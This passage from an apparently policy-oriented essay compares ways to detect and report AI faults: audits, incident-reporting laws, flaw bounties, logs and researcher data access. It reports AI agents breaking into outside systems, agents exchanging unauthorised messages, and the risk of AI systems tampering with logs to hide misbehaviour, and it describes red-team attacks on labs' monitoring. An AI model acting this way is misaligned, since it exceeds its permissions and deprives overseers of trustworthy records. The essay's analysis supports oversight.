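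The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The promised controls focus on stopping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such controls might have stopped the break-ins that came to light in summer 2026, but they wouldn't prevent bad refunds, since the shoe shop's agent had permission to pay them.

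### Faults that come and go between visits

Periodic audits are poorly suited to faults that appear only in use. If an auditor visits every *T* days for *v* days, the chance that a visit overlaps with a fault lasting *d* days is (*d* + *v*) / *T*, as long as that is below one. The three changes that made Claude Code worse lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. An auditor who came for a week every quarter would have had a 45%, 24% and 12% chance, respectively, of being there while they were in effect. The auditor would also have had to test under the conditions that triggered the fault. For example, the bug that discarded the agent's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour.

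Auditors can read a company's records of past faults, but they will mostly find those that the company noticed and wrote down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its assessment period ended on 16 March, so it could not include the unauthorised messages between agents that OpenAI's staff first saw in late May.

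Brundage and colleagues want three kinds of checking: occasional deep audits of things that change slowly, such as management; extra reviews after a major release or incident; and continuous automated monitoring of the rest. Every finding would come with a list of its assumptions and would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

An auditor can also test the provider's monitoring instead of the product. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. When the provider fixes one, its monitoring stays better after the auditor leaves, so a short audit can have a lasting effect.

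### Duties to report incidents

Three laws require AI developers to report incidents, though New York's RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | How soon | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
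| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The EU duty applies to "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. The details are in the code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a report must include the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the repair. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and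 must keep the documents for at least five years.

California's law covers fewer events. A developer must report deaths or injuries that result from a model escaping control or an intruder gaining access to its weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer must also report harm from a catastrophe. If a model deceives the developer to get around controls, the developer must report this when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law would not cover the shoe shop's refunds under any reading. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a duty to report the break-in would depend on how one reads the clause about deception.

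These laws restore the reporting step for serious incidents, and a regulator that receives reports from several companies can connect them. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it more than six months later. A deadline of 15 days, or even 24 hours, would have made no difference during those months, because it starts only when the developer learns of the incident.

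The European code partly deals with this. Signatories must watch the news, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, and give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report it. California also lets the public report incidents to the state. The shoe shop's bookkeeper could then write to someone besides the provider, though probably not about a fault this small.

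The public cannot yet judge how well the reporting duties work. California keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SB 53 has since required large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents.

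Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to exchange information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help them connect cases much faster than a regulator would. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement, and the agreement does not include the public.

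California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which does little to discourage a company with billions in revenue from staying silent. The state's protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers may matter more. It makes employees more likely to speak out, and in the previous section's example, one employee in 30 doing so is enough to expose a fault.

### Researchers who report AI flaws

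*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form that identifies the system tested and explains how to reproduce the flaw. Providers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security holes, and offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because the same flaw often occurs in several companies' models.

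Under an ordinary bounty programme, if a researcher tells one provider that its model accepts printed labels as proof of arrival, nobody else has to hear about it. The centre could warn the other providers, and perhaps the shops too.

Company programmes are narrower than this. When OpenAI started its bounty programme in 2023, it excluded problems with what the model says. Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, mainly for flaws that let an attacker steal data or make a product do something harmful, and asked people to send complaints about the content of answers through the product's feedback button instead. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a method that reliably defeated the filters meant to stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. These programmes were not designed to find a fault like the one in the refund agent, which needs no attacker.

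Such a fault is also harder to demonstrate than a flaw in Chrome. If the agent gets one refund in fifty wrong, a researcher needs about 150 test returns to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. The provider then has to run about as many tests to confirm it. A programme that accepted every kind of error would also attract worthless reports like those that overwhelmed curl and Google's open-source bounty in 2026. Requiring a measured error rate would keep out many of these, but also some valid reports from people who can't afford the tests.

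Brundage and colleagues support a safe harbour for good-faith research and auditing, but only for people who follow established practices, and only if someone remains liable for any harm. A provider's promise of safe harbour also can't bind its customers, so the shoe shop could still ban a researcher who sends in fake returns.

### What the copyright exemptions allow

American copyright law prohibits people from breaking digital locks on protected works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In October 2024 the Librarian ruled on two requests relevant to error detection, one for vehicle data and one for AI research.

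Copyright rules now allow vehicle owners to break a digital lock to read, store and share their vehicle's operational data, including diagnostic data and telematics, or to have someone do it for them. This removes a legal risk for independent mechanics, but it does not oblige carmakers to provide the data or legalise the sale of tools for breaking the locks. It also does not help with data that exists only on the carmaker's servers.

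The Librarian of Congress refused an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical restrictions on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office concluded that the problems the exemption's supporters described came mostly from the companies' control over their own services. An exemption from the law on digital locks would not stop a provider from closing a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use.

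The refusal is frustrating for researchers, but the reasoning seems right. A car's owner can open it without asking permission, but a researcher studying a hosted model depends on the provider for continued access. A safe harbour for AI research therefore has to protect that access as well as shield researchers from legal action.

### Logs, change notices and monitoring tools

Customers can detect some errors themselves if they have the records. Microsoft widened access to its logs after the Exchange Online intrusion, and the leading AI providers already let customers export their agents' sessions. With these records, the shoe shop could notice and trace faults in its own refunds. If every provider recorded the same events in the same format, an outside firm could write one alert and run it for a hundred shops. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025)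 lists several existing tools for this kind of recording, including OpenTelemetry.

A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat the tools that record AI actions as critical to security. The safest copy is sent to the customer's own storage as each event happens, because neither the agent nor the provider can easily change it there.

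Notices of changes would help investigators trace errors. Brundage and colleagues describe how much can change while the model stays the same, including its standing instructions, filters, tools, memory and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. Few shopkeepers would read a notice about each of these, but an investigator could use a searchable, dated list to compare the start of the bad refunds with what the provider had changed that week. Users would still get no warning of effects that the provider did not expect. When Anthropic changed how Claude Code cleared old reasoning, for example, it did not know that the change contained a bug. A provider might also reasonably object that details of a new filter would help people get round it, but it could publish only the date and kind of change.

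An independent monitoring firm comes closest to replacing the integrator. It can monitor many customers' logs, link related incidents and warn all of the customers. However, it sees only the events that the provider records, and if it uses the provider's own model to read the logs, it may miss the same faults as the provider. It also has to compete with monitoring that the provider includes in the price of the platform. If the firm succeeds, a provider may buy it, as OpenAI bought Promptfoo.

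### Opening deployment data to researchers

Only the provider can search all its customers' sessions. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities, to see whether researchers study how AI behaves in real use. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues give two explanations. One is commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publicise problems with its own product. The other is that outsiders lack the data. The universities' low share is consistent with the second explanation, because they don't sell the products.

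In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) propose that providers give researchers structured access to logs and traces from systems in use. They divide the useful information into who uses a model, how it is used, and what harm results. They compare this information with the anonymised payment data that card companies send to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which publishes it. Similar data from AI providers might show an unusual rise in refunds across thousands of shops without naming any of them.

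Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and politics. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom. They mention that such monitoring could be limited to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. The shoe shop would qualify because it runs an autonomous agent. The agent's logs are mostly about shoes, but they also contain customers' names and addresses.

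Sharing data also creates security risks, because anyone who holds a provider's logs becomes a target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and another in which attackers probed its systems. METR believes no sensitive information was taken in either. Sharing usage data can also expose trade secrets, since a competitor could use it to decide which customers to approach.

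Leaving the data with the provider is one way to reduce all three risks. A researcher could send the provider a question, such as how many shops paid more refunds than they received returns in the week after an update, and get back only the total. Stein and Dunlop mention software that lets researchers work with data they never see. This would restore the ability to connect cases, which exported logs do not. But the provider would still decide which records the software can search, so someone, perhaps an auditor, would have to check that no records were missing.

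Legal liability is another obstacle, because a company that opens its logs may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Strauss and colleagues think companies will probably need a safe harbour of their own before they agree to open them. But if that protection were too broad, it could stop the shoe shop from using the researchers' evidence to recover its money.

None of these substitutes repairs a fault directly. An integrator could at least add a line to its own instructions, while an auditor or researcher usually has to persuade the provider to act. The table shows which of the other steps each substitute helps with.

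| Substitute | Helps most to | Helps somewhat to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits by invited evaluators | Disclose | Notice, trace | The provider controls access, and short-lived faults fall between visits |
| Licensed verifiers | Disclose | Notice | Still only a bill, limited to catastrophic risks |
| Duties to report incidents | Report | Connect, disclose | Cover only grave incidents that the company has noticed |
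| Flaw reports with a safe harbour | Report, disclose | Notice, connect | Rare faults are expensive to prove, and many programmes exclude ordinary errors |
| Exportable logs | Notice, trace | Report | Small customers lack the skills, and each sees only its own cases |
| Notice of changes | Trace | Notice | Gives no warning of unexpected effects |
| Independent monitoring tools | Notice, connect | Trace, disclose | Depend on the provider's logs and may share its blind spots |
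| Researchers' access to deployment data | Connect | Notice, disclose | Privacy risks, and the provider selects the data |
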